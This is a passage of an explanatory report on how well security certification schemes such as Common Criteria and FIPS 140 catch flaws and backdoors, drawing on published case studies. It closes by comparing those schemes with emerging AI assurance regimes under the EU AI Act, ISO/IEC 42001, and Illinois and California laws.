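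Most vulnerable products had no maintenance update. According to sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, which contains the code for the study, only about 40 certificates had both an update and a recorded vulnerability. Known flaws also don't seem to explain why certificates end early. The researchers found that only two of the 43 certificates valid for less than a year had a recorded vulnerability.

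Most of the recorded flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, were the most common, with 892 of the 3,114 vulnerabilities. Failure to check input came second, with 487. The eight most common weaknesses in a separate study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products, so certification doesn't appear to change the kinds of mistakes that remain.

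There is no comparable count for FIPS 140. The Masaryk group also collects FIPS certificates, but *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) lists matching them to vulnerabilities under "What we're failing at". Janovsky's example was TPM-Fail, the timing leak in an STMicroelectronics chip. The vulnerability database and the FIPS certificate list the same chip but different firmware, so a program can't tell whether the validated version is vulnerable. He suggested that NIST and vendors give every module an identifier in the database's format.

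### Evaluation level and severity

If higher levels work, products certified at those levels should have fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, and measured severity by the standard score in the database.

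| Requirement that increases | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for weaknesses (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Tests by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control of changes to the product | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedure for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL had about as many recorded vulnerabilities as the others, but theirs were less severe on average. The researchers call the correlations with severity strong, but that overstates them. A correlation of −0.28 means that the EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

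It is also unclear whether stricter evaluation caused the difference. A small, simple product is easier to certify at a high level and gives an attacker fewer ways in, so its flaws might have been less severe anyway. The sample for severity was fairly small, because a product without a recorded vulnerability has no average severity score.

The figures also don't show which part of an evaluation helps. Change control, which is largely procedures and records, correlates with severity as strongly as the search for weaknesses does, to within 0.01. The EALs bundle these requirements, so a product that meets stricter requirements in one area usually meets stricter ones in the others.

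The last row of the table shows that products whose vendors promised better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, and more severe ones. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they don't report whether this result could be due to chance. A vendor that handles reports well may also publish more of its flaws, which would make its products look worse in the database.

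The researchers also excluded smart cards, which make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 and above, because the industry seldom reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smart cards, ROCA on 16 cards and a side channel in the chip of Google's Titan security key on seven. A text search for the version number of the ROCA library turned up 32 certificates, twice as many as the database had linked to the flaw. The correlations therefore apply mainly to network devices, operating systems and other software. They provide almost no evidence about AVA_VAN.5, the grade at which evaluators missed EUCLEAK.

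### A few chips beneath many certificates

Many certified smart cards share the same chips, but a count of flaws treats every product as separate. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped the connections between products in *Chain of trust* (2024) by finding every certificate whose documents mention another certificate's number. They found 2,712 such references among 5,394 products.

Some references only point to an older version of the same product. To separate these from references to a shared component, the researchers labelled 400 references by hand. They then trained a program to classify the rest from the surrounding sentences, with an error rate of around 10%. By this measure, 62% of smart cards reuse something from another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smart cards.

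The most widely reused product was an Infineon chip with the library affected by ROCA. Seventy-seven other products depended on it directly or indirectly. In November 2023, 23% of valid smart cards depended on the ten most reused products, all of them chips. The researchers also write that at least 10% of all certified products depend on about a dozen components. Their detailed figures suggest slightly less for the top ten, about 8%, since smart cards account for only about a third of certificates. Products with more dependants tend to have higher EALs.

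The researchers estimated how far a flaw would spread by examining the most reused product in each of 15 groups of connected products. They read 245 references by hand and found that in 69% of them, the later product used the whole component. On average, a serious flaw in the most reused product could reach 70% of its group. The 70% is an estimate of exposure, because a card that doesn't call the faulty function is safe. It also excludes the largest group, whose 707 products were too many to check.

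References can also help find products at risk. The original TPM-Fail paper named one affected Common Criteria certificate, and the Masaryk group found six that matched the vulnerable firmware. But references don't reveal every shared part. The researchers followed references from two products in an Austrian warning about ROCA and reached over 100 certificates, but not the one for Estonia's identity card, which used a different chip with the same library.

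Old evaluations can stay in use for a long time. Under Dutch and German rules, a laboratory has to reassess the oldest certificate in a composite product every 18 months. References to older evaluations appeared in 1% of the Dutch cases and 23% of the German ones, although unpublished reassessments may explain part of the difference. The researchers also saw vendors respond to a vulnerability by narrowing what the next certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when a chip can't be updated, but the newly certified product still has the flaw.

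The same researchers revised the study in 2025, using almost 6,000 certificates. According to sec-certs' *Research*, a list of the group's papers with their abstracts, they again found that about a dozen components underlie at least 10% of certified products. The revision also covers trends in assurance levels, certificate lifetimes and the use of particular algorithms.

### Flaws that laboratories caught

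Public vulnerability records show flaws that evaluators missed or were not asked to look for. The best evidence of what they caught comes from figures that NIST gathered from FIPS 140 laboratories.

| Year | Modules with security flaws | Algorithms with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80 of 164 (49%) | 88 of 332 (27%) |
| 2011 | 61% | 8% |
| 2014 | About half | Not given |

Annabelle Lee, then director of the validation programme, presented the first set at a conference, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). The flaws in modules concerned physical security, random number generation or key management. Nearly all the products also had mistakes in their documentation.

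The 2011 figure for modules comes from NIST's handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, which states that vendors corrected the flaws during testing. The figure for algorithms comes from the companion handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*. Vassilev, Feldman and Witte (2014), in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reported the last figure as an observation by the programme's staff and gave no count.

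The share of algorithms with flaws seems to have dropped sharply between 2002 and 2011. Vendors may have learned to run the tests themselves before going to a laboratory, or may have submitted more code that had already passed in another product. However, a NIST page still online in October 2012 gave 27%, perhaps because nobody had updated the 2002 figure. The share of modules with flaws shows no such improvement.

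These figures are good evidence that testing removes real mistakes before products reach government buyers, but they are less useful for measuring how much safer the products become. NIST didn't say what counted as a flaw or how serious the flaws were, and a predictable key is much more serious than a weak seal on a case. The data also came from the laboratories that did the testing.

In the 2011 handout, NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had "less than a 50 percent chance" of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This follows if every flaw that the laboratories reported made the cryptography incorrect and vendors would otherwise have sold the same modules unrepaired. But some vendors may have relied on the laboratories to find mistakes that they would otherwise have looked for themselves. The laboratories found no flaws in the remaining 39% of modules,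 but they may have missed some.

### Why the counts can't settle the question

None of these studies compared certified products with otherwise similar uncertified ones, which researchers would need to do to measure the effect of certification. Vendors that seek certificates tend to sell to governments, and they need enough money and staff to get through an evaluation. Such vendors might write better code than their competitors even without being evaluated, or they might sell larger, more complicated products in which flaws are more likely.

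Popularity distorts the comparison further. Suppose two products each start with 20 flaws. A laboratory removes eight from one of them, and these never enter the public record. That product is certified, sells widely and attracts researchers, who find six of the remaining 12. The other product has no certificate and few users, and outsiders find only two of its 20 flaws. The public record now shows six flaws in the certified product and two in the uncertified one, although the certified product had eight fewer after the laboratory's work.

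Laboratories could supply some of the missing data by publishing the number and severity of the flaws they find at each level. Researchers could then see whether searches at AVA_VAN.5 find more flaws than searches at AVA_VAN.3 in similar products. They still wouldn't know how many flaws both searches had missed.

The counts are least informative about deliberate backdoors, because whoever plants one has every reason to keep quiet, while someone who finds a buffer overflow often has a reason to report it. The intruders' change to ScreenOS stayed out of the public record for more than three years, so a count made during that time would have missed it. Once a backdoor becomes public, it adds one entry to the database, like an accidental flaw. A low count can suggest that a product has few ordinary bugs, but it is very weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor in it.

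## Why did the schemes miss these flaws?

Critics of Common Criteria and FIPS 140 offer five main explanations: the standards are too weak, vendors decide what the laboratory examines, evaluators have too little time and can't see some flaws, vendors choose and pay the laboratory, and a certificate covers only one version of a product. One way to test each explanation is to ask whether the laboratory would probably have found the flaw if that one thing had been different. By that test, weak standards and tests explain the most cases. There is much less evidence that paying the laboratory changed the result, although the conflict of interest is real.

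### Passing a weak standard

High-security locks in the United States have to resist picking for a set time. Many that passed could still be opened by "bumping", in which the attacker inserts a cut-down key, turns it lightly and taps it with a soft hammer until the pins jump. The standards didn't mention bumping. In *Certification and Evaluation*, an economic analysis of such schemes, Anderson and Fuloria write that the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could easily handle.

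Some cryptographic standards had similar gaps. The standard for the X9.31 generator didn't require an unpredictable key, so the fixed key in FortiOS conformed to it. NIST's rules required the suspect constants in Dual_EC. Neither scheme made laboratories check how unpredictable the primes from Infineon's RSA library were. A more careful laboratory applying the same requirements could still have passed all three.

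Any missed flaw can be blamed on a missing test, so this explanation is informative only if somebody could have written a better requirement at the time. For the X9.31 generator, somebody could have, because Kelsey and three colleagues published the weakness in 1998, 13 years before NIST advised against using it. According to Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification*, they thought an attacker was unlikely to learn the key. That may be one reason nobody corrected the standard. Cohney and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that NIST had little incentive to improve the description once it planned to retire the generator, while vendors went on implementing it as written.

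NIST could have acted even earlier on Dual_EC, since a patent application described the attack before the standard came out. ROCA is less clear because nobody had published an attack on Infineon's primes. But the schemes could have required evaluators to examine how a chip chooses its primes before anyone knew of the attack.

In other cases the standard was adequate but the test was too narrow. ScreenOS was supposed to use X9.31, but the laboratory tested X9.31 code that never ran in normal use. Checkoway and colleagues point out that Juniper had followed accepted practice by using an approved algorithm, comparing its output with published answers, and feeding the output of a doubtful generator into a second one. No required test checked whether these three measures worked together in the finished product. Similarly, the OpenSSL module of 2007 and the FIPS series of YubiKeys passed because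 the algorithm tests didn't cover what the self-tests left behind.

The schemes have a reasonable defence. Fixed requirements let governments accept one another's results, and FIPS laboratories that test against them have reported security flaws in about half of all modules. NIST has also dropped X9.31 and Dual_EC, and laboratories now examine the raw noise from which a module gets its randomness. Examining the noise would still not reveal a flaw like ROCA, in which the library used good noise badly.

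### Boundaries and assumptions

The IBM 4758, a hardware security module, was the first product to reach FIPS 140 Level 4. Its designers surrounded the electronics with a dense mesh of conductors inside a compound of similar colour and chemistry, so an intruder could hardly remove one without breaking the other. Anderson and other researchers instead attacked the software that ran on it, which the certificate didn't cover, and extracted keys. Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers hadn't known that the certificate covered only the hardware.

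The SanDisk and Verbatim USB drives apparently had the same problem, since the password check ran on the owner's computer. Taiwan's faulty citizen cards ran in a mode that their FIPS certificate excluded.

A security target can also leave out the hardest threat. Iceland set up a national medical database in the late 1990s. Its security targets listed passwords and audit logs but avoided discussing in detail inference controls, which stop people from deducing private facts from permitted queries. A user who can't open a patient's record might ask how many 43-year-old dentists in one small town take a certain drug. If the answer is one, and she knows the town's only 43-year-old dentist, she learns that he takes the drug. A laboratory could confirm that the passwords and logs worked without ever considering such queries.

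In most cases, however, the flaw was inside the boundary, so a wider one would not have helped. Juniper's validations covered whole gateways, Infineon's certificates covered the functions behind ROCA and EUCLEAK, and the ProtectServer card's memory errors were in its validated firmware.

The United States now favours Common Criteria profiles with exact conformance, which take most of the choice of what gets evaluated away from vendors. FIPS 140 vendors still draw their own boundary, and they often have good reason to draw it narrowly. The maker of a software library, for example, can't test every product that will contain it. This becomes a problem when a buyer assumes the library's certificate covers the whole product.

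### Too little time, or nothing to see

Laboratories plausibly lacked the time to complete the EUCLEAK attack, which took Thomas Roche about two years. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why they didn't notice the odd timing pattern he started from, because they evaluated the two models he attacked about ten times.

Limited time is an even weaker explanation in other cases, because quick checks would have exposed the ROCA pattern and the fixed X9.31 keys, and an automatic record of which code ran would have exposed the ScreenOS counter error.

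Even with more time, an outsider who examined only the output of Dual_EC could not have told whether Q had been chosen to create a backdoor. Cohney and colleagues similarly point out that a tester who doesn't look inside a device using X9.31 can't detect a fixed key, because the output looks equally random with any key.

Evaluators can use other methods to find some flaws that output tests miss. Comparing the keys in two copies of a product would have exposed a fixed X9.31 key. Reading the Dual_EC code would not have been enough without proof of where Q came from, and neither scheme required that proof.

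### Vendors choose and pay the laboratories

Anderson and Fuloria begin their economic argument with George Akerlof's "market for lemons". A town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are worth $2,000 and half are unreliable and worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so soon almost every car on the market is a bad one worth $1,000. A trustworthy inspection would help both honest sellers and buyers.

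A buyer of security products is in the same position, and a certificate is meant to be the inspection. It tells the buyer something only if it costs less to get for a good product than for a bad one. If certificates are cheaper than real improvements, they may even attract the worst sellers. Ben Edelman studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme. Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, report his finding that 5.4% of the sites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. A website seal involves far less testing than a Common Criteria evaluation, so these figures illustrate the danger but don't measure it for either government scheme.

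Under the Orange Book, the US criteria of the 1980s, engineers at a division of the NSA evaluated products themselves. A vendor first had to find a government sponsor, and the evaluation often took two to three years, so certified products were well behind the market. European governments let commercial laboratories do most of the evaluation work at the vendor's expense, and Common Criteria adopted that model.

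Suppose one laboratory takes a year to evaluate a product and finds eight flaws, while another takes six months and finds three. Both evaluations end with the same certificate. The vendor saves money by choosing the second laboratory, the buyer can't see the difference, and the first loses a customer. Moore calls this "test-shopping", and Anderson and Fuloria call its effect on standards a race to the bottom.

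Governments try to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and reviewing their work. Anderson and Fuloria doubt that the threat of losing a licence is credible, because they knew of no laboratory that had lost one, however many vulnerabilities later turned up in products it had evaluated. In their example from the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited its industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then oppose the proposals only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it accepted them.

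### The bank terminals of 2008

The most detailed study of this problem concerns the terminals where shoppers type their card's PIN. Britain's banks required these terminals to be evaluated, and one evaluation was called a Common Criteria evaluation. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace most banking certification standards back to a 1970 task-force study known as the Ware report.

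In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the most widely used card terminals in the UK, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. When a customer inserted a card, the chip sent the terminal the card's details, including a copy of its magnetic strip, and the terminal sent the PIN to the chip for checking. Neither message was encrypted, so anyone who tapped the wire between card and terminal could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it, with the PIN, to withdraw cash abroad.

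Both terminals protected the banks' own keys fairly well. The Ingenico model had a switch that detected opening and a sensor mesh that detected drilling. But it had a compartment at the back for optional cards, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment's wall could reach the data line. For the Dione model, the researchers drilled a hole 0.8 mm wide and inserted a needle.

Visa had approved both models. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four criteria: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or fitting a device to steal PINs had to cost that much, take more than ten hours, or be detectable. The researchers concluded that neither model met any of the four. A laboratory had also evaluated the Ingenico model against a protection profile from APACS, the UK banks' trade association. The profile required terminals to detect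 or resist an added tapping device.

In November 2007 the researchers informed Visa, APACS, the manufacturers and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then supervised the country's Common Criteria laboratories. The substantive replies came in February 2008, when the BBC was about to broadcast a film in which the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop and read a journalist's card details and PIN.

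APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods, and it refused to name the laboratory or release its report. GCHQ replied that reports on certified products had to be public, but this terminal had only been "evaluated". A licensed laboratory had examined it using Common Criteria, but no government body had reviewed the work and issued a certificate. APACS itself had approved the terminal on the basis of the secret report. According to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the web page by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson about the study, GCHQ knew nothing about the device.

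GCHQ would object if somebody falsely called a product "Common Criteria Certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few shoppers or judges were likely to know the difference. The scheme's own website listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products", and one of the researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

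GCHQ's distinction is a fair defence of government certification, because certifiers can't be blamed for missing a flaw in a product they never reviewed. But the distinction doesn't excuse the laboratory, which held a government licence to do this kind of work. GCHQ also argued that its involvement in evaluating each certified product counters any race to the bottom. The terminal study can't be used to test that claim, because GCHQ wasn't involved in evaluating the terminals.

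The study also does not establish that the laboratory was lenient because of who paid it. The evaluators may not have thought of the paperclip. The researchers also described a thin circuit board, which they had not built, that a thief could slip into the card slot to read the same data. They doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent this. If they were right, the profile required something impossible. A strict laboratory would then have had to fail every terminal and would soon have had no customers in this market.

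The banks had reasons not to want a strict test. They drew up the list of approved terminals, but merchants bought the terminals and customers were often blamed for the fraud. Drimer and colleagues estimate that the banks saved perhaps $1 per card by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN. With 70 million accounts, that comes to about $70 million.

The researchers proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who found a vulnerability in equipment the public has to rely on. The certification body would pay $10,000 for a vulnerability in a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so it would lose money if a laboratory it supervised was careless. They also wanted the certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and take action against anyone who used it for an uncertified product.

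In the other cases, the laboratories had a visible conflict of interest. NIST told Cohney and colleagues that the laboratories' dependence on vendors' fees was a problem, and SAIC's laboratory helped write the security target for ScreenOS before judging the product against it. But none of the published accounts contains evidence that a laboratory noticed one of these flaws and kept quiet, or skipped a test to please a vendor. An experiment could test for such effects directly by planting the same flaws in several products and comparing laboratories paid by the vendor with laboratories paid by somebody else.

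### One frozen version

A Common Criteria certificate no longer applies once the vendor changes the evaluated part of the product, even to fix a security flaw. The vendor can ask for "maintenance", a review of only the changes, but Kaluvuri and colleagues found that just 22% of certified products used it. Excluding chips and smart cards, the share was about 15%. They also note that an evaluation at EAL4 can take one to two years, by which time the vendor has often released a new version.

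FIPS 140 creates the same conflict. In 2007 OpenSSL released patches for the faulty self-test in its validated module, but a patched module was no longer validated. Federal users had to keep running the flawed software or "patch it and go out of compliance", according to Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module*. The project asked its laboratory for a "letter change", which the validation programme could approve to include the repair in the validated version. In the announcement that Metzger forwarded, Steve Marquess warned vendors that validations of products derived from the module would effectively be revoked as well.

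The rules also affected how OpenSSL wrote its next module. Marquess's team knew of several ways to implement the continuous test for repeated output and had discussed them at length with laboratories. The team kept to an approach that reviewers had already accepted, because the earlier trouble had involved that test and because the validation programme "abhors novelty of any kind", in the words of OpenSSL's 2013 announcement. The team's code for the test contained the bug that stopped Dual_EC from working.

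A vendor with an urgent fix could not count on quick approval, although one of Juniper's certificates moved to a newer ScreenOS release after 15 days.

US rules still favour the validated version in principle. NIST treats non-validated cryptography as no protection, and this includes a module that somebody has patched without approval. During the move to FIPS 140-3, however, FedRAMP lets cloud providers choose the safer module even if it has no active validation, though they should record the lack of validation as an open vulnerability.

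Nearly all the flaws were already in the version that the laboratory examined, so freezing the version explains why they lasted more than why they were missed. The exception is the Q that intruders planted in later releases of ScreenOS. Extending certificates automatically to every update would have spared OpenSSL's users their dilemma, but Juniper's certificates would then also have covered the intruders' Q, which no laboratory had examined.

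### Suspending and withdrawing certificates

When a certification body learns of a flaw, it can warn buyers by withdrawing the certificate, as NIST did for the YubiKey FIPS series. In the OpenSSL case, NIST rejected only the random number generator, so the rest of the module remained formally validated but was almost useless.

The certificates for the ProtectServer card and Juniper's gateways became "historical" for reasons unrelated to their flaws, so a buyer who sees that status can't tell whether a module is outdated or researchers have broken it. Agencies can still keep historical modules in existing systems.

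Infineon's Common Criteria certificates were still active when Roche published EUCLEAK. The EUCC, the newer European scheme, allows a certificate to be suspended or withdrawn if the vendor fails to deal with a vulnerability. APACS, which ran its own approvals, refused to withdraw its approval of the Ingenico terminal.

Withdrawing a certificate quickly can also hurt users. Agencies that relied on OpenSSL lost their validated generator before a repaired one was available. A certification body may have good reason to wait for a replacement, but it could publish a warning next to the certificate in the meantime.

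### What did find the flaws

Outsiders found most of the flaws, usually with less access than an evaluation laboratory has.

| Method | Access needed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a published standard | None beyond the text | The weakness in Dual_EC |
| Reading public certification papers | The vendors' security policies | Fixed X9.31 keys at 12 vendors |
| Bulk analysis of public keys | Public directories, plus some cards for ROCA | Taiwan's weak keys, ROCA |
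| Reverse engineering | A copy of the software | The ScreenOS counter error, the key in FortiOS |
| Malformed commands | The card and control of its server | Memory errors in the ProtectServer |
| Laboratory measurement | The device and timing equipment or a probe | EUCLEAK, TPM-Fail, Minerva |
| Probing the hardware | Terminals costing under $20 each | Unprotected data lines in PIN terminals |
| The vendor's own code review | Source code | The intruders' Q and password in ScreenOS |

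Some of this access took effort to get. Cohney and colleagues could examine FortiOS closely partly because they had found a separate vulnerability that gave them more control over the device.

The outsiders' main advantages were freedom and motivation. They could choose a promising target, spend months on one function and follow a clue that no test procedure mentioned. Finding a flaw earned them a publication, whereas for a laboratory it meant delaying a paying customer. But the list includes only successful searches, and outsiders examine few products. More than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first open evaluation of any. They had to keep the names of the merchants they worked with secret, because the merchants feared retaliation from their banks.

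The last row of the table matters most for deliberate backdoors. Juniper found the unauthorised changes to ScreenOS in what it called an internal code review, the only listed method that requires the vendor's source code. Outside researchers worked out what the intruders had done within weeks, but only after Juniper had announced the changes. The weakness in Dual_EC was easier for outsiders to find because its constants were in a public standard.

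### How the explanations fit the cases

The table below shows, for each explanation, whether changing that factor alone would probably have led the laboratory to find the flaw. "Unknown" means the public record has too little information to judge.

| Case | Weak standard or test | Boundary or assumptions | Limits on evaluators | Vendor-paid laboratory | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | Yes | No | Output looks random | No | No |
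| ScreenOS, counter error | Yes | No | Code is easy to misread | Unknown | No |
| ScreenOS, intruders' Q | No | No | Output looks random | No | Yes |
| FortiOS, fixed key | Yes | No | Output looks random | Unknown | No |
| OpenSSL, 2007 | Yes | No | Output looks random | Unknown | Only slowed repair |
| YubiKey FIPS series | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| SanDisk and Verbatim drives | In part | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
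| ProtectServer | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Taiwan's citizen cards | In part | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| ROCA | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| EUCLEAK | No | No | Too little time | Unknown | Only slowed repair |
| Minerva, Atmel card | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| PIN terminals | No | Yes | No | Possibly | No |

Better requirements or tests would probably have been enough to catch the flaw in eight of the 13 cases. In three more, the boundary or the assumptions mattered most. Of the remaining two, EUCLEAK was most plausibly missed for lack of time, and no laboratory had been asked to examine the intruders' Q. These are well-known failures rather than a random sample, so the proportions may differ for flaws in general.

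The column for vendor-paid laboratories is mostly "Unknown" because contracts and full evaluation reports are confidential. These gaps are not evidence that payment made no difference. Commercial pressure might explain why the FIPS laboratories passed twelve policies that described a fixed key, but so might overwork or inexperience, which NIST also mentioned. Vendors may also exert pressure earlier by influencing the standard itself, as they did with the locks.

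Changing who pays the laboratories would not have been enough in most of these cases. A laboratory with no financial interest in the result would still have had to test Dual_EC with the NSA's constants, and could still have passed a product that used the X9.31 generator with a fixed key. It might have been more willing to look beyond the required tests, but the schemes would also have had to give it time to do so and authority to fail a product for what it found.

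## Which AI assurance schemes work like product certification?

The closest match to Common Criteria and FIPS 140 is one procedure in the European Union's AI Act, in which an outside body examines a particular AI system and issues a certificate. Most other AI assurance schemes examine the company that builds the system. Some also test its models, but the laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 deal mainly with procedures, documents and auditors.

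### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act builds on EU rules for goods such as toys and radios. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that under these rules a manufacturer tests its product against agreed standards, keeps technical documentation, declares that the product complies and accepts legal responsibility if it doesn't. For riskier products, an accredited outside assessor called a "notified body" must also review the design and run tests.

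The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or identify people by their faces. But under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers do this assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses. The maker of a recruitment program checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. No laboratory or government reviewer examines the program before it goes on sale, so the assessment gives a buyer less assurance than Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certification.

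Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body to do the assessment. AI that is part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's assessment, which often involves a notified body too.

A notified body first examines the provider's quality management system and documentation, and it can also examine the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can run others. It can access the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

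The certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. In that case, the assessor may have seen only the plan for the change and not the changed system.

The provider defines the system's "intended purpose", which limits the assessment much as the assumptions in a security target do. A face recognition system that performs well with an airport's cameras may do much worse with a street camera at night.

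General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't need a conformity assessment. Their developers have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed at that time.

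### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation hires a certification body, which audits these arrangements and issues a certificate. The certificate is normally valid for three years, with a shorter audit each year.

If a company's rules require a risk assessment and a manager's signature before each release, the auditor can pick several releases and check that each has both. The auditor doesn't have to run the models or decide whether they are safe enough, because the standard doesn't set a level of performance that a model must reach.

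This makes ISO/IEC 42001 the most purely process-based scheme compared here. It resembles the part of a Common Criteria evaluation in which the laboratory checks how a vendor tracks changes and protects its development site, but involves no product testing.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate such developers but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

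The developer writes much of what the auditor checks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring each large developer to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and its own use of its models. The framework's role is therefore like that of a security target. One developer might promise to test each model for hacking ability once before release, while another promises to repeat the test every month. Both can pass if they keep their promises, although the second has promised more testing.

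Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to testing the product. These readings overlap, because an auditor can hardly check a developer's risk assessment without looking at the risks. But none of the three mentions a duty to test a model, so the scheme is best classed as process-based.

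Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from documenting procedures to showing that they operate as intended. That difference matters because documents can be wrong, as Juniper's were when they named a random number generator that never ran. An Illinois auditor could miss a similar error by only reading the documents, but might catch it by tracing what happened to a real model.

The auditor must get access to all necessary materials. However, DLA Piper (2026) found no provision giving a state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of government IT, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation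 and $3 million for later ones.

None of these accounts mentions a government review of the auditor's work. An Illinois developer would be "evaluated" but not "certified", in the terms GCHQ used for the British PIN terminals.

### California designates and registers auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

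An applicant for this status must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, whereas FIPS 140 laboratories cannot choose their own. Two designated auditors could test the same model differently, which would make test-shopping easier. The agency can reduce this risk through its designation criteria, which it has yet to write.

The auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. It must also state publicly that it doesn't endorse any AI system. A developer may still want an audit as protection against lawsuits, because an audit that follows the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the developer's system caused harm.

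*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That fits the designation system, but the law creates something like a list of licensed laboratories whose work does not lead to a certificate.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. Under SB 813's definition, these audits concern compliance with state law. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give the audited company a signed report and must not have interests that would impair the auditor's independence. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final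 version, according to its summary, bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both.

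The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord does not name a common auditor or a test method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, much as the lock makers in effect wrote their own standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves".

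An auditor could meet the accord's terms by examining procedures or by trying to make a model bypass its safeguards. The accord therefore fits neither category until each company decides what its auditor will do.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

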